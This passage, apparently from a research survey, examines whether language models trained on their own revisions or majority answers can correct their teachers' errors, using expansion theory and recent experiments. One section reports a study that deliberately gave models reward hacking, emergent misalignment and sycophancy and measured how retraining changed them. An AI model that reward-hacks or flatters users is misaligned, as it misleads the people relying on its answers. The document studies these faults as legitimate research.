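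Published results mostly concern improvement over the drafts. In comparisons by crowdworkers, Bai and colleagues' fine-tuned model was more harmless than the model that had written the drafts, though less helpful. The revisions scored better on harmlessness than the drafts, and the scores rose with each revision. A student that merely imitates better data would produce the same results. The main experiments do not compare the trained model's responses with the revisions. Researchers could run the revision process on fresh prompts and ask the same judges to compare its output with the trained model's one-step answers.

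### Prompts as inputs

The most natural way to apply the theory is to treat prompts as inputs and paraphrases of a prompt as its neighbors, much as Lang and colleagues did with film reviews. The label is the kind of answer, such as which number the response gives for a math problem or whether it complies with a dangerous request.

Several premises carry over to questions with one right answer. Each question has one true label, a good paraphrase should not change it, and a consistent student gives the same answer to every wording. But separation is still a strict condition. If 2% of paraphrases independently changed the right answer, about 18% of questions with ten paraphrases would have at least one that did. The theorem of Wei and colleagues cannot guarantee an improvement once this share of questions, μ, exceeds about 4.2%.

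A model's own revisions satisfy expansion only in part. All questions with the answer 342 form one class, but no paraphrase turns a question about apples into one about trains, so the wordings of each question are connected only to each other. If the revisions are wrong for every wording of a question, that set of mistakes has no neighbors outside itself. The theorem of Cai and colleagues fits this case better because it needs expansion only within each subpopulation, which here means the wordings of one question. But it also requires the right answer to be the most common one across the wordings of each question.

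Broader labels, such as "helps" and "refuses", would put many more prompts in each class. They would also make small changes riskier, because replacing "my neighbor's wifi" with "my own wifi" turns a request the model should refuse into one it should help with.

### A hundred questions in ten wordings

Suppose there are 100 questions, each in ten paraphrases, and about 20% of the 1,000 revised answers are wrong. The wrong answers to any one question are all the same. The student answers all ten paraphrases of a question with the answer that most of the revisions for that question give.

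| Where the wrong revisions are | Wrong revisions | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the ten wordings of every question | 20% | 0% |
| All ten wordings of 20 questions | 20% | 20% |
| Six of the ten wordings of 33 questions | 19.8% | 33% |

If two of a question's ten revisions are wrong, each mistake has eight correct neighbors, and following the majority corrects it. If every revision is wrong for 20 questions, the student can copy all the revisions and still be perfectly consistent, so consistency corrects nothing. If six of a question's ten revisions are wrong, consistency adds mistakes, because the student keeps the 198 wrong answers and also replaces 132 right ones, for a total of 330.

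The last result depends on the wrong revisions agreeing. If the six wrong revisions were split evenly among three different answers, the four right revisions would be the largest group, and the student's error would fall to zero.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how real mistakes are distributed. The researchers gave 13 models, none newer than GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic filters removed those that changed the meaning. For each question, the researchers recorded each model's average accuracy over all wordings and whether its most common result was correct.

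On GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, the majority result was more accurate than the average for all 13 models, by 2.0 to 5.1 points. GPT-4.1 was right on 89.7% of wordings on average, and its majority result was right on 93.6% of questions, so a vote would remove about 38% of its errors. On SimpleQA, which contains hard factual questions, the majority result was less accurate than the average for 11 of the 13 models. For example, GPT-4o fell from 17.4% to 16.3%. Only GPT-4.1 gained, by one point.

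Many of the math errors therefore seem to be slips on particular wordings, which agreement among paraphrases could correct. When a model doesn't know a fact, most wordings fail and the occasional right answer is outvoted. However, these were direct answers rather than revisions, and nobody trained a student on them. The vote on the factual questions was also over grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted), so different wrong answers counted as the same result. This could make the majority look less accurate than it would in a vote over the answers themselves.

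Some math errors persist too. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) describes a word problem on which three prompting methods failed on every instance, answering about 162 instead of 342. Training a model to agree with its own majority answer would reinforce such an error. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) identifies this risk in a related method, which increasingly rewards agreement even when the shared answer is wrong.

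### Responses as inputs

We could instead treat a prompt and a response together as the input. The label is then "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and neighbors are responses that differ by a small edit. This seems to suit self-revision, since a critic judges responses.

Fine-tuning presents every revision as a good response, so the training data contain only one of the two labels. The teacher in effect labels every revision "acceptable" and mislabels every unacceptable one, whereas Wei and colleagues' theorem requires it to mislabel less than a third of each class. A student that labels everything acceptable would match the teacher exactly and be perfectly consistent.

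This translation would work better for a student that learns to be a critic from both favorable and unfavorable verdicts. A bad response that the critic missed might then have close variants that it caught. *Reflect* comes somewhat closer to this in another experiment, which trained on 1,364 pairs of original and revised responses. But a pair shows only which response should be better, and the original may also have been acceptable.

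Separation is a more basic problem. Suppose the right answer to a question is 342, and answers that differ in exactly one digit count as neighbors. All 27 neighbors of 342 are wrong, as are 26 of the 27 neighbors of 341. A student that gives most neighbors the same label will therefore tend to reject the right answer along with the wrong ones.

Such edits are easy to find in ordinary text. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made small changes to test examples that usually change the correct label. They changed "two dogs" to "three dogs" in a description of a picture, swapped the dates of events in a passage, and changed a question about whether pupils should wear uniforms to one about whether schools should ban them. Experts typically took one to three minutes per example.

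They also rewrote 488 film reviews, once each, to reverse the sentiment. If these rewrites count as allowed changes, one per review is enough to bring μ close to 100%.

Models of that time often missed the changes. On DROP, a reading test that involves numbers and dates, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2. People scored within about three points of their original results on three of the four datasets they were tested on, and 6.8 points lower on the fourth, so harder questions explain little of the models' drop.

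Current models still have trouble with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) compared answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the models had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated that answer to the negated question 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Few people ask questions like these, but they show that giving neighboring inputs the same answer is a fault when their correct answers differ.

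Measuring similarity with a neural network may not help. In *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark that pairs each math problem with a thorough rewording and three near-copies, each with a small edit that changes the problem. Public text-embedding models almost never ranked the rewording as the closest match, because the near-copies share more of the original's words. Neighborhoods based on these models would connect problems with different answers before connecting two versions of the same problem.

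Researchers can keep μ low by allowing only edits known to preserve the solution. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes renaming the variables in a problem, which preserves the solution, from changing its numbers, which alters the answer. But allowing only renaming connects far fewer texts, so it also reduces expansion.

### Probabilities over texts

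A language model assigns a probability to every possible response. We could group responses that mean the same thing and treat each group as a class. For a given question, a model might assign 70% of its probability to responses with the right answer and 30% to those with a wrong one.

This describes fine-tuning most accurately but keeps the least of the theory. Wei and colleagues assume that each input has exactly one true class, but a request for advice or a poem has many good answers with different meanings. If a response's neighbors are rewordings with the same meaning, every neighbor of a wrong response is also wrong, so shifting probability between them corrects nothing. Any correction would have to come from related prompts, which returns to the case of paraphrased questions.

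The usual training loss doesn't correct such mistakes either. Fine-tuning maximizes the average log-probability of the revisions. With enough data and flexibility, the best student gives each text the same probability as the teacher, so if 30% of the teacher's sampled revisions are wrong, 30% of the student's sampled responses will be wrong.

Someone could then pick the student's most likely meaning, which is right in this example. That would remove the error by voting among answers to one prompt, without using neighbors. Picking the most likely text is less reliable. Suppose the right answer has 60% of the probability, spread evenly over 60 wordings, and the wrong answer has 40%, spread evenly over four. Each right wording has a probability of 1% and each wrong one 10%, so the most likely text is wrong.

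A vote also needs some disagreement among the revisions. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that when a prompt leaves the topic open, models with post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) largely settle on a topic before they produce the first word. If the same holds for answers, most revisions of a prompt will make the same mistake.

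### Training without a consistency term

Standard fine-tuning on revisions does not penalize a student for answering two paraphrases of a question differently, so the objective does not favor correcting the teacher over copying it. Pretraining may make a model somewhat consistent, but not enough to justify assuming consistency. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's results conflicted between wordings of the same question for 15% of the GSM8K questions and 30% of the SimpleQA questions.

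*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) offers the closest evidence on what an explicit consistency term changes. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to have particular faults, trained them again by various methods, and measured the change in how often the faults appeared. The faults included reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), emergent misalignment (broader harmful behavior caused by training on narrow bad advice), and sycophancy, which they tested with math problems in which the user suggests a wrong answer.

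In the self-refinement method, the model writes a draft, improves it, and trains on the improved version. Two other methods use pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue that tends to trigger the fault, such as the user's guess. Output consistency training teaches the model to give the same answer with the cue as it gave without it. Activation consistency training instead makes the network's internal activations match across the two prompts. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

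| Training method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-training on the model's own answers | −7.1 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +7.8 |
| Output consistency | −48.5 | −17.5 | +10.0 |
| Activation consistency | −55.2 | −17.2 | +18.8 |

The explicit consistency methods had the largest effects in both directions. Africa and Mani point out that their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even without the cue, so the training spread sycophancy to more prompts. Earlier work had applied the activation method to ordinary models, whose answers without the cue are usually sound, and the method reinforced that behavior. In the worked example, too, agreement helps when most answers in a neighborhood are right and does harm when most are wrong.

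Results varied widely between runs, and the faults were artificial. Sycophancy also rose mainly in base models. Across the methods, it rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama models and stayed almost the same in the instruction-tuned ones.

Plain self-training comes closest to a test of pseudo-label correction, because the old model's answers are the training labels. Reward hacking fell in 14 of 20 runs. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a result at least this good would occur about 6% of the time. Africa and Mani attribute the drop mainly to a shift in the kind of text the model trains on, not to agreement between answers. Almost any further training might also weaken a fault that brief fine-tuning had just introduced.

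They suggest that reward hacking is easier to remove because it takes many forms, while sycophantic replies follow a fixed template. The training labels that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This is only indirect evidence about neighborhoods, because it compares two models on the same prompts rather than one model on paraphrases.

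### A student that can fit its own mistakes

Lang and colleagues' film-review student had trouble copying the mistakes of the two-word rule. In self-revision, the student is often the same model that wrote the revisions, or one of similar ability, so it should fit their mistakes much more easily.

Asvin G. and Lindsey provide indirect support for this. Each of the five large models they compared was more certain about the next word when reading its own responses than when reading other models' responses to the same prompts. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. But the experiment measured certainty, not ease of training. A model may also find its revisions less predictable than its drafts, because it wrote them with a critique in its context.

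The missing critique may also make some revisions hard to copy. The student is given only the prompt, so it has to produce in one step an answer that the teacher reached in several. The revisions it fails to learn may be the ones that fixed the hardest problems, rather than the wrong ones.

Students that fit wrong labels may improve little or not at all. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on labels the models had produced for increasingly difficult problems. When the models labeled the hard problems directly, they gained little or nothing on addition and on finding routes through grids. They improved much more when the labels were built from their answers to easier parts of the problems.

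For addition, the researchers made labels by joining the sums of separate blocks of digits, which gives a wrong result whenever one block carries a digit into the next. Training on these labels first raised accuracy and then lowered it, evidently because the models learned the systematic mistakes instead of correcting them. When the researchers removed the examples with such carries, the models kept improving and could even solve those sums too.

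### When critic and author share blind spots

A model that criticizes its own drafts does not provide the independent second view used in co-training, because the same model wrote the drafts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the draft, and that internal feedback cannot identify knowledge that the model lacks. *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) explicitly connects training on AI feedback to self-training by treating it as a form of pseudo-labeling, and names erroneous self-feedback as a major source of failure.

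Shared blind spots can also leave behind the mistakes that are hardest for a student to correct. Suppose 40% of drafts are wrong, half because the model has learned something false, which affects every wording of a question, and half because of slips on particular wordings. If the critic catches three quarters of the slips but only a quarter of the learned errors, the error rate falls to 20%, with 5 points from slips and 15 from learned errors. Revision halves the error rate but raises the proportion of mistakes with no correct neighbors from one half to three quarters.

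*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) tested how well models repair errors without outside help. The researchers planted small errors in responses, such as a swapped name or a reversed operator, and asked Gemini-3-Flash to improve them. It fixed 81.7% of the responses by itself and 90.9% with user feedback, so feedback halved the number left unfixed. Planted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own, because it might never have made them.

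A poor critique doesn't always prevent a good revision. When Bai and colleagues inspected critiques from their 52-billion-parameter model, many were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally more harmless than the drafts. In large models, asking for a revision without a critique produced almost the same harmlessness scores. The improvement apparently came mostly from the instruction to write something less harmful. An instruction to be accurate is less likely to fix factual errors, since it doesn't supply the missing fact.

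Some methods add information from outside the model. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the revision prompt depends on whether the draft was correct, so the model doesn't have to detect its own failures. A separate judge can also help, but it may have weaknesses. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested whether nearly 40 reward models, which score responses for use in training, could detect subtle errors. Even the best had trouble beating chance when the style of the responses was misleading.

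### What a direct measurement would require

There seems to be no published estimate of the expansion factor c for responses written by language models. The method Lang and colleagues used for film reviews could be adapted to questions with known answers. Researchers would grade revisions for many wordings of each question, train several students on those revisions, and calculate the same ratio, counting different wordings of the same question as neighbors.

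Faghih and colleagues' results roughly indicate how many mistakes have correct neighbors. Some models would have answered up to about 30 percentage points more questions correctly if one right answer among all the wordings of a question had been enough. For a model that is right on half of the original questions, this would mean that 30 of every 50 mistakes have at least one correct neighbor among the paraphrases tested. Expansion from correct to wrong answers could then be at most about 0.6 for those paraphrases. It could be much lower under average-case consistency, because a single correct wording among many wrong ones contributes little to the average.

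## What happens when language models train on their own outputs

Some training methods reward a language model for answers that agree with its other answers, and others train it to imitate its own answers. Researchers have compared models trained each way with the original model, but without measuring expansion.

### Majority answers as labels

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the pseudo-label for a math problem is the model's most common answer. Each training step takes 16 problems and samples 32 solutions to each. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Each step computes the labels from the current model's answers, so they change as the model changes.

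The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems from outside all three. At its peak, each run roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. With two of the sets, this peak accuracy matched that of reinforcement learning with the true answers. With the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems (DAPO), the model reached about 75% of the accuracy it eventually achieved with true answers.

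The DAPO run then collapsed. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and fell, while the reward suddenly jumped. By step 1,200 the model was answering every problem with incoherent text and the number 1. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO too. Accuracy also rises and then falls in Balcan and colleagues' co-training recursion, but it falls there because wrong labels spread from example to example. In the DAPO run, the language model learned to ignore the problem it was given.

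Wei and colleagues' theory helps explain the collapse. A model that answers 1 to everything is perfectly consistent, but it would contradict nearly all of a fixed set of pseudo-labels. If the labels instead come from the model's latest votes, they also become 1 and the disagreement disappears. Wei and colleagues' label-free theorem excludes such a model by requiring it to use every label often enough, but majority-vote training has no such requirement.

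Fixing the labels in advance should therefore help. When the researchers trained the model on the original model's stored majority answers, training was much more stable, and the model did about as well as with updated labels. Fixed labels prevent the model from changing the target to suit its answers, but they don't correct majority answers that were wrong at the start.

Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse, at least through three passes over the data. The researchers could pick these problems without knowing the answers, by choosing the ones where the most solutions agreed. On the easy problems, about 90% of solutions soon agreed with the majority, which probably left little reward to gain from giving every problem the same answer.

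### Whether the student beats the vote

A model can double its accuracy in this way without any pseudo-label correction. A majority vote over 32 solutions is usually more accurate than a single solution, so the model can improve a lot just by learning to give its earlier majority answer in a single try.

One experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing for correction. After the researchers trained the model on the test problems without the answers, its majority votes became slightly more accurate, and the improvement was larger on larger test sets. Rewarding the majority answer to a problem cannot by itself overturn that majority, so the improvement presumably came from training on the other problems. Expansion theory relies on this kind of influence between examples, but the experiment does not show which problems affected which.

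*Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison. The researchers trained two models to prefer solutions whose answers had large majorities, then tested them on two sets of math problems (GSM8K and the hardest MATH problems) and two sets of science questions (ARC-Challenge and GPQA). The table gives accuracy in percent.

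| Model and test | Original, one answer | Original, vote of eight | Trained, one answer | Trained, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 84.2 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 84.5 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GPQA | 32.4 | 34.3 | 33.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 22.6 | 25.6 | 25.1 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 90.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
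| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 89.1 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GPQA | 30.6 | 33.7 | 34.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 45.4 | 54.6 | 49.6 | 55.7 |

In seven of the eight rows, a single answer from the trained model is less accurate than the original model's vote. Training gave the model part of the advantage of voting, but rarely made it more accurate than its labels. However, the trained model's own vote is more accurate than the original model's vote in every row, so the trained model may have learned something more. Several of these differences are only a few tenths of a point.

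Selecting solutions by majority answer can also leave faulty reasoning in the training text. Jang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to check solutions to GPQA questions, and it found faulty reasoning in many whose answers were both popular and correct. Their method therefore has the model estimate how likely its reasoning is to be true, and favors solutions with high estimates. After this training, the model's single answers on both science tests were 0.5 to 3.4 points more accurate than the original model's highest-rated answers out of eight. On both math tests, they were less accurate. The science results are the best sign of pseudo-label correction in these experiments, though they do not show that neighboring questions caused it.

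### Why training on exact samples is neutral

Imitating one's own answers, without any vote or selection, should on average change nothing. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, give the argument. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y. Training on y moves the weights in the direction ∇log p(y), which makes y more likely. If the answers come from the model itself, the average direction is

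Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose a model answers "Paris" 70% of the time and "Lyon" 30% of the time, and is then trained on those answers. "Paris" appears more often in the training data, but each example has a smaller effect because the model already gave it a higher probability. If the model has a single adjustable score for "Paris" over "Lyon", each "Paris" raises it in proportion to 0.3 and each "Lyon" lowers it in proportion to 0.7. Since 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7, the effects cancel on average. This holds whichever answer is correct, so this training doesn't tend to correct mistakes.

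In practice, models do become more confident when they train on their own answers. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The entropy of its answers, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell by 60% over the first four rounds. The researchers traced the fall to two common training choices.

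One is truncated sampling. The sampler kept only the most likely next words, up to a total probability of 95%, so a word with a probability of at least 95% was certain to be chosen. The share of steps with such a word rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds. As the model grew more confident, truncation removed more of its remaining uncertainty.

The other is training on each answer twice. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. If it answers each question once, about 70 answers will be right. A model that memorizes these answers becomes certain of all 100 but is still right on about 70. Repetition pushes the model toward this outcome because the model fits the sampled answers rather than the probabilities behind them.

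| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, truncated sampling | 88.1% |
| One pass, truncated sampling | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

The third and fourth rows use the same number of training steps, so repetition has an effect beyond that of the amount of training. The last row fits the prediction of no average change, but that row and the second each come from a single run.

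With two passes and truncated sampling, accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed over the five rounds, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. After adjusting for the original model's overconfidence, Sumit and colleagues found that confidence ended 4.9 points above accuracy. Among the 20% of answers in which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The model did not train on these questions, so the experiment cannot show whether it corrected any of its own training answers, but the results give no evidence that plain imitation improves a model's knowledge.

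In a single run, training on only the more confident half of the answers left the model overconfident by 4.6 points, while training on a random half left it almost unchanged.

### Agreement across wordings

Majority voting rewards agreement among several answers to the same prompt. A consistency term like the one in Wei and colleagues' theorem would instead reward agreement between answers to different wordings of a question. *Co-rewarding* comes closer to this, because it labels each wording using the model's answers to another.

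Suppose a question has ten wordings. The model is right 90% of the time on eight of them and 30% of the time on the other two, and it always gives the same wrong answer when it errs. If each wording is labeled with the model's most common answer to it, the two difficult wordings get wrong labels, and training on those labels makes the model more likely to repeat both mistakes. A single vote over the answers to all ten wordings would give the right answer 78% of the votes and correct both labels.

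Exchanging labels between wordings at random still leaves a fifth of the labels wrong on average, but a difficult wording now usually gets its label from an easy one. Its label therefore no longer depends on what makes the wording difficult. Similarly, in co-training, labels from one view can look random from the other. If the model were wrong on most of the wordings, however, either method would reinforce the mistake, as Africa and Mani's consistency training reinforced sycophancy.

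An experiment could compare separate votes, pooled votes and exchanged labels, using the same total number of samples for each. If pooling or exchanging corrected more mistakes on difficult wordings than separate votes did, that would be evidence that neighbors help beyond voting alone.

### Sharpening toward the model's favorite response

Several recent theorems guarantee some kind of improvement without assuming expansion. Some concern sharpening, which moves probability toward the responses the model itself rates highly. Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed sharpening as a main driver of self-improvement and analyzed a single round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to repeated rounds.

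The reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model. Each round trains a new model to maximize its average reward minus λ times its divergence from the current model. The ideal new model raises the current probability of each response to the power 1 + 1/λ, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

With λ = 1, each round squares the probabilities and renormalizes them. If the only two possible responses start at 60% and 40%, the first rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds. The second falls to 4%, even if it is the right one. Plain imitation of exact samples has no such reward, so it has no systematic tendency to sharpen the distribution.

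The theorem of Fu and colleagues assumes that the available models include the ideal solution. It also assumes that, for every prompt and in every round, the model's most likely response has a probability of at least c and beats the runner-up by a log-probability margin of γ. Let n be the number of samples per round, and let κ₀ be the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its most likely response. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the top response has a probability of at most 1 − δ is then at most on the order of

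1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

Extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Fu and colleagues emphasize that the second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially, so the effect of a poor starting model disappears over repeated rounds. But c covers the starting model as well, so κ₀ is at most 1/c and the second term is never larger than the first. Both terms can also be very large for long responses. If the model's top response has 100 words and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.003%, so κ₀ is about 38,000 for such responses.

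Unlike expansion, this guarantee concerns when a model will become confident in its top-ranked response, not whether that response is correct. Any conclusion about accuracy would require assuming that the top-ranked response is usually correct, which may not hold if correct answers are split among many wordings.

The two theories make different predictions about questions on which the original model's most probable answer is wrong. Sharpening should raise the probability of these wrong answers. If the expansion assumption holds, a student trained for consistency should correct some of them, mainly on questions with many correctly answered neighbors.

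### When models choose better than they answer

Models are often better at picking out a good answer than at producing one in a single try. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory on this difference. In its method, the model writes several responses, scores them, and discards those with low scores. It then trains on the remaining response with the highest average log-probability per word.

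Let Uₛ be the model's average uncertainty about an ordinary response, measured by negative log-probability, and Uᵥ its uncertainty about the selected ones. Sun and colleagues assume that both fall at rates that depend on the gap between them:

dUₛ/dt = −αE, dUᵥ/dt = −βE, with E = k(Uₛ − Uᵥ) − b.

In these equations α and β are rates of improvement, and α is not the teacher's error here. Because α is larger than β, the gap shrinks exponentially toward a limit. If b = 0 and α is twice β, a starting gap of 1 closes as Uₛ falls by 2 and Uᵥ by 1. By this measure, the model ends up better than its initial selections because the selections improve too.

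In the experiments, training without the true answers raised Phi-4-mini's accuracy on its training problems from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K. Exponential curves fit the measured uncertainties well, but this only mildly supports the theory, since many quantities that level off look exponential over ten rounds of training. Sun and colleagues also took the equations from an analogy with potential energy in physics rather than deriving them from how networks learn.

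They then replaced some of the selected responses with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. This added an average of 1.2 points on MATH for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it changed accuracy by only +0.1 and −0.8 points, respectively. DeepSeek-V3 answered about 91% of the GSM8K problems correctly, not far above the 88% to 89% the two models had reached by themselves.

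This account supplies a premise missing from expansion theory. Wei and colleagues take the pseudo-labels as given. A model's ability to choose well among its own responses explains how it can produce labels more accurate than its ordinary answers, but not how a student could become more accurate than the fixed labels it trains on. In the experiments, the selected responses remained more accurate than ordinary ones throughout training.

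Researchers could separate the effects of selection and expansion by selecting the responses once and keeping them fixed. If good selection explains all of the improvement, the student's accuracy should approach but not exceed that of the responses. If the student exceeded that accuracy, mostly by correcting mistakes that had correct neighbors, expansion would be the better explanation.

### Labels built from easier answers

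A model can also get better labels by breaking a hard problem into easier ones. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin and colleagues bound how often the combined answers are wrong. Let ε be the share of examples on which the model gets at least one part wrong, and ξ the share on which the rule for combining the parts would fail even if every part were right. The label error ρ, measured on the examples that pass a filter, is then at most

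ρ ≤ ε + ξ.

Suppose a problem has three parts, the model gets each part wrong 2% of the time, and the combining rule always works. Then at most 6% of the combined labels are wrong. If the model gets 30% of such problems wrong when it answers directly, the combined labels are a clear improvement.

With plenty of data, a student trained on these labels has an error of at most 2ρ, which is 12% in this example. The student that fits the labels best disagrees with at most a fraction ρ of them, and a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong, so its error is at most the sum of the two. The student is therefore guaranteed to be more accurate than the original model, but not necessarily than the labels it was trained on. Lowering the bound below ρ would require a further assumption about how the wrong labels are distributed, such as expansion.

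A model trained on accurate labels can still fail on kinds of examples that its training data leaves out. In one task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The researchers made long strings by joining two short ones and used the longer of the two parts' longest runs as the label. This label is wrong when a longer run crosses the join, and a filter removed those strings from the training data. The model then failed on such strings, and its accuracy was close to zero when the crossing run was three symbols longer than any run in the parts.

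In the addition task, by contrast, the model had seen carries elsewhere in the numbers, which may explain why it could handle carries across a join without training on them. The contrast fits Lang and colleagues' requirement that unlabeled examples have labeled neighbors.

A test with text-processing commands shows a more gradual effect. Qwen3.5-2B knew 119 individual commands and trained on sequences it had assembled from its own answers. Its accuracy on test sequences was 88% when all the commands had appeared in training sequences, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. The model did better on sequences that shared more commands with the labeled ones, but nobody defined neighborhoods for these sequences or measured c.

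The compositional theory therefore provides a teacher accurate enough for expansion arguments to apply, much as the solver–verifier account does, but it also gives a reason to worry about coverage. Researchers could test for expansion in this setting by leaving some wrong combined labels in the data and varying how many similar problems have correct labels, while keeping the total share of wrong labels fixed. If the student learned from the labels alone, the number of correctly labeled similar problems would not affect how many mistakes it corrected.

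Imperfect labels can also be useful when the model is then trained with another source of feedback. On chains of five string operations, reinforcement learning with true answers made no progress by itself because the small model never produced a correct solution. After brief training on combined labels, 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily with the same method. The true answers corrected the remaining mistakes, so the result is not evidence of pseudo-label correction.

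### What pretraining gives a strong student

Strong students that correct weak teachers usually have extensive pretraining. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that they need it. They model each input as a random vector of d numbers that varies most along one direction, v. The true answer depends only on the input's position along another direction, v*. Pretraining finds v from unlabeled data, and the student starts from v when it trains on the teacher's labels.

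If v is close enough to v*, and if the teacher's mistakes don't distort the training signal too much, the student stays near v*. The bound on its average squared distance from v* moves toward

7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ².

Here δ is the step size and G is the amount of noise in training. The constant φ limits how far the teacher's mistakes can shift the average training signal, and μ measures how strongly true labels would pull the student toward v*. A student that starts from a random direction learns almost nothing from a number of examples proportional to d, even if all the labels are correct.

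The bound limits the student's distance from the truth but doesn't compare it with the teacher's, so it doesn't prove that the student is better. In this model, the student could also copy the teacher exactly, which would fit the labels perfectly. In the researchers' simulations, well-pretrained students quickly became more accurate than the teacher and then slowly drifted back toward its error rate, so the advantage depended on stopping training early.

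Yao and colleagues also tested 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved during pretraining. Teacher models with about 1 billion parameters labeled which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless, and the larger student models learned from these labels. Students from early in pretraining did worse than their teachers, but later ones did better, until the improvement leveled off.

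Students were also more accurate when a linear classifier could better identify the right answers from their internal representations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the classifier's performance accounted for about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. The students were themselves linear classifiers on the same kind of frozen representation, so a strong relationship is not very surprising.

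Pretraining could work through expansion, by supplying a premise that expansion theory assumes but doesn't explain. Lang and colleagues' factor c depends on which mistakes the student can make. Pretraining may give similar texts similar representations, which would make it hard for the student to copy isolated mistakes. Researchers could check this by estimating c and the student's consistency at each saved checkpoint. If both rose around when students began to beat their teachers, pretraining would probably be working at least partly through expansion.

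Researchers could also rearrange the wrong labels without changing how many there are, the student or φ. According to the bound of Yao and colleagues, the arrangement makes no difference once φ is fixed, but expansion theory implies that the student should correct fewer mistakes if most of the mislabeled examples' neighbors are also mislabeled.

### Bringing out features the student already has

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) gives a more detailed account of what a weak teacher might contribute. In the paper's setup, the strong model has many skills, each of which depends on one direction, or feature, in its representation. Pretraining has narrowed down where each feature lies but has not found the feature for the target task. The weak model has learned this one task well. The strong model generates inputs related to the task and learns from the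 weak model's scores for them.

The theorem shows that many of the strong model's neurons will align with the right feature. The number of training steps scales roughly as s^(3/2), where s is the dimension of the region that pretraining has identified, and does not depend on the much larger dimension of the whole input. The strong model also keeps its other skills if enough neurons serve them. The proof covers only the first layer of a two-layer network.

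In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and s = 128, neurons for the target task that started out favorably reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right feature, where 1 is perfect. Neurons for another skill kept an alignment close to 1 with their own feature. With ordinary fine-tuning on the target task, however, neurons for the other skill reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the target feature and largely lost their original role.

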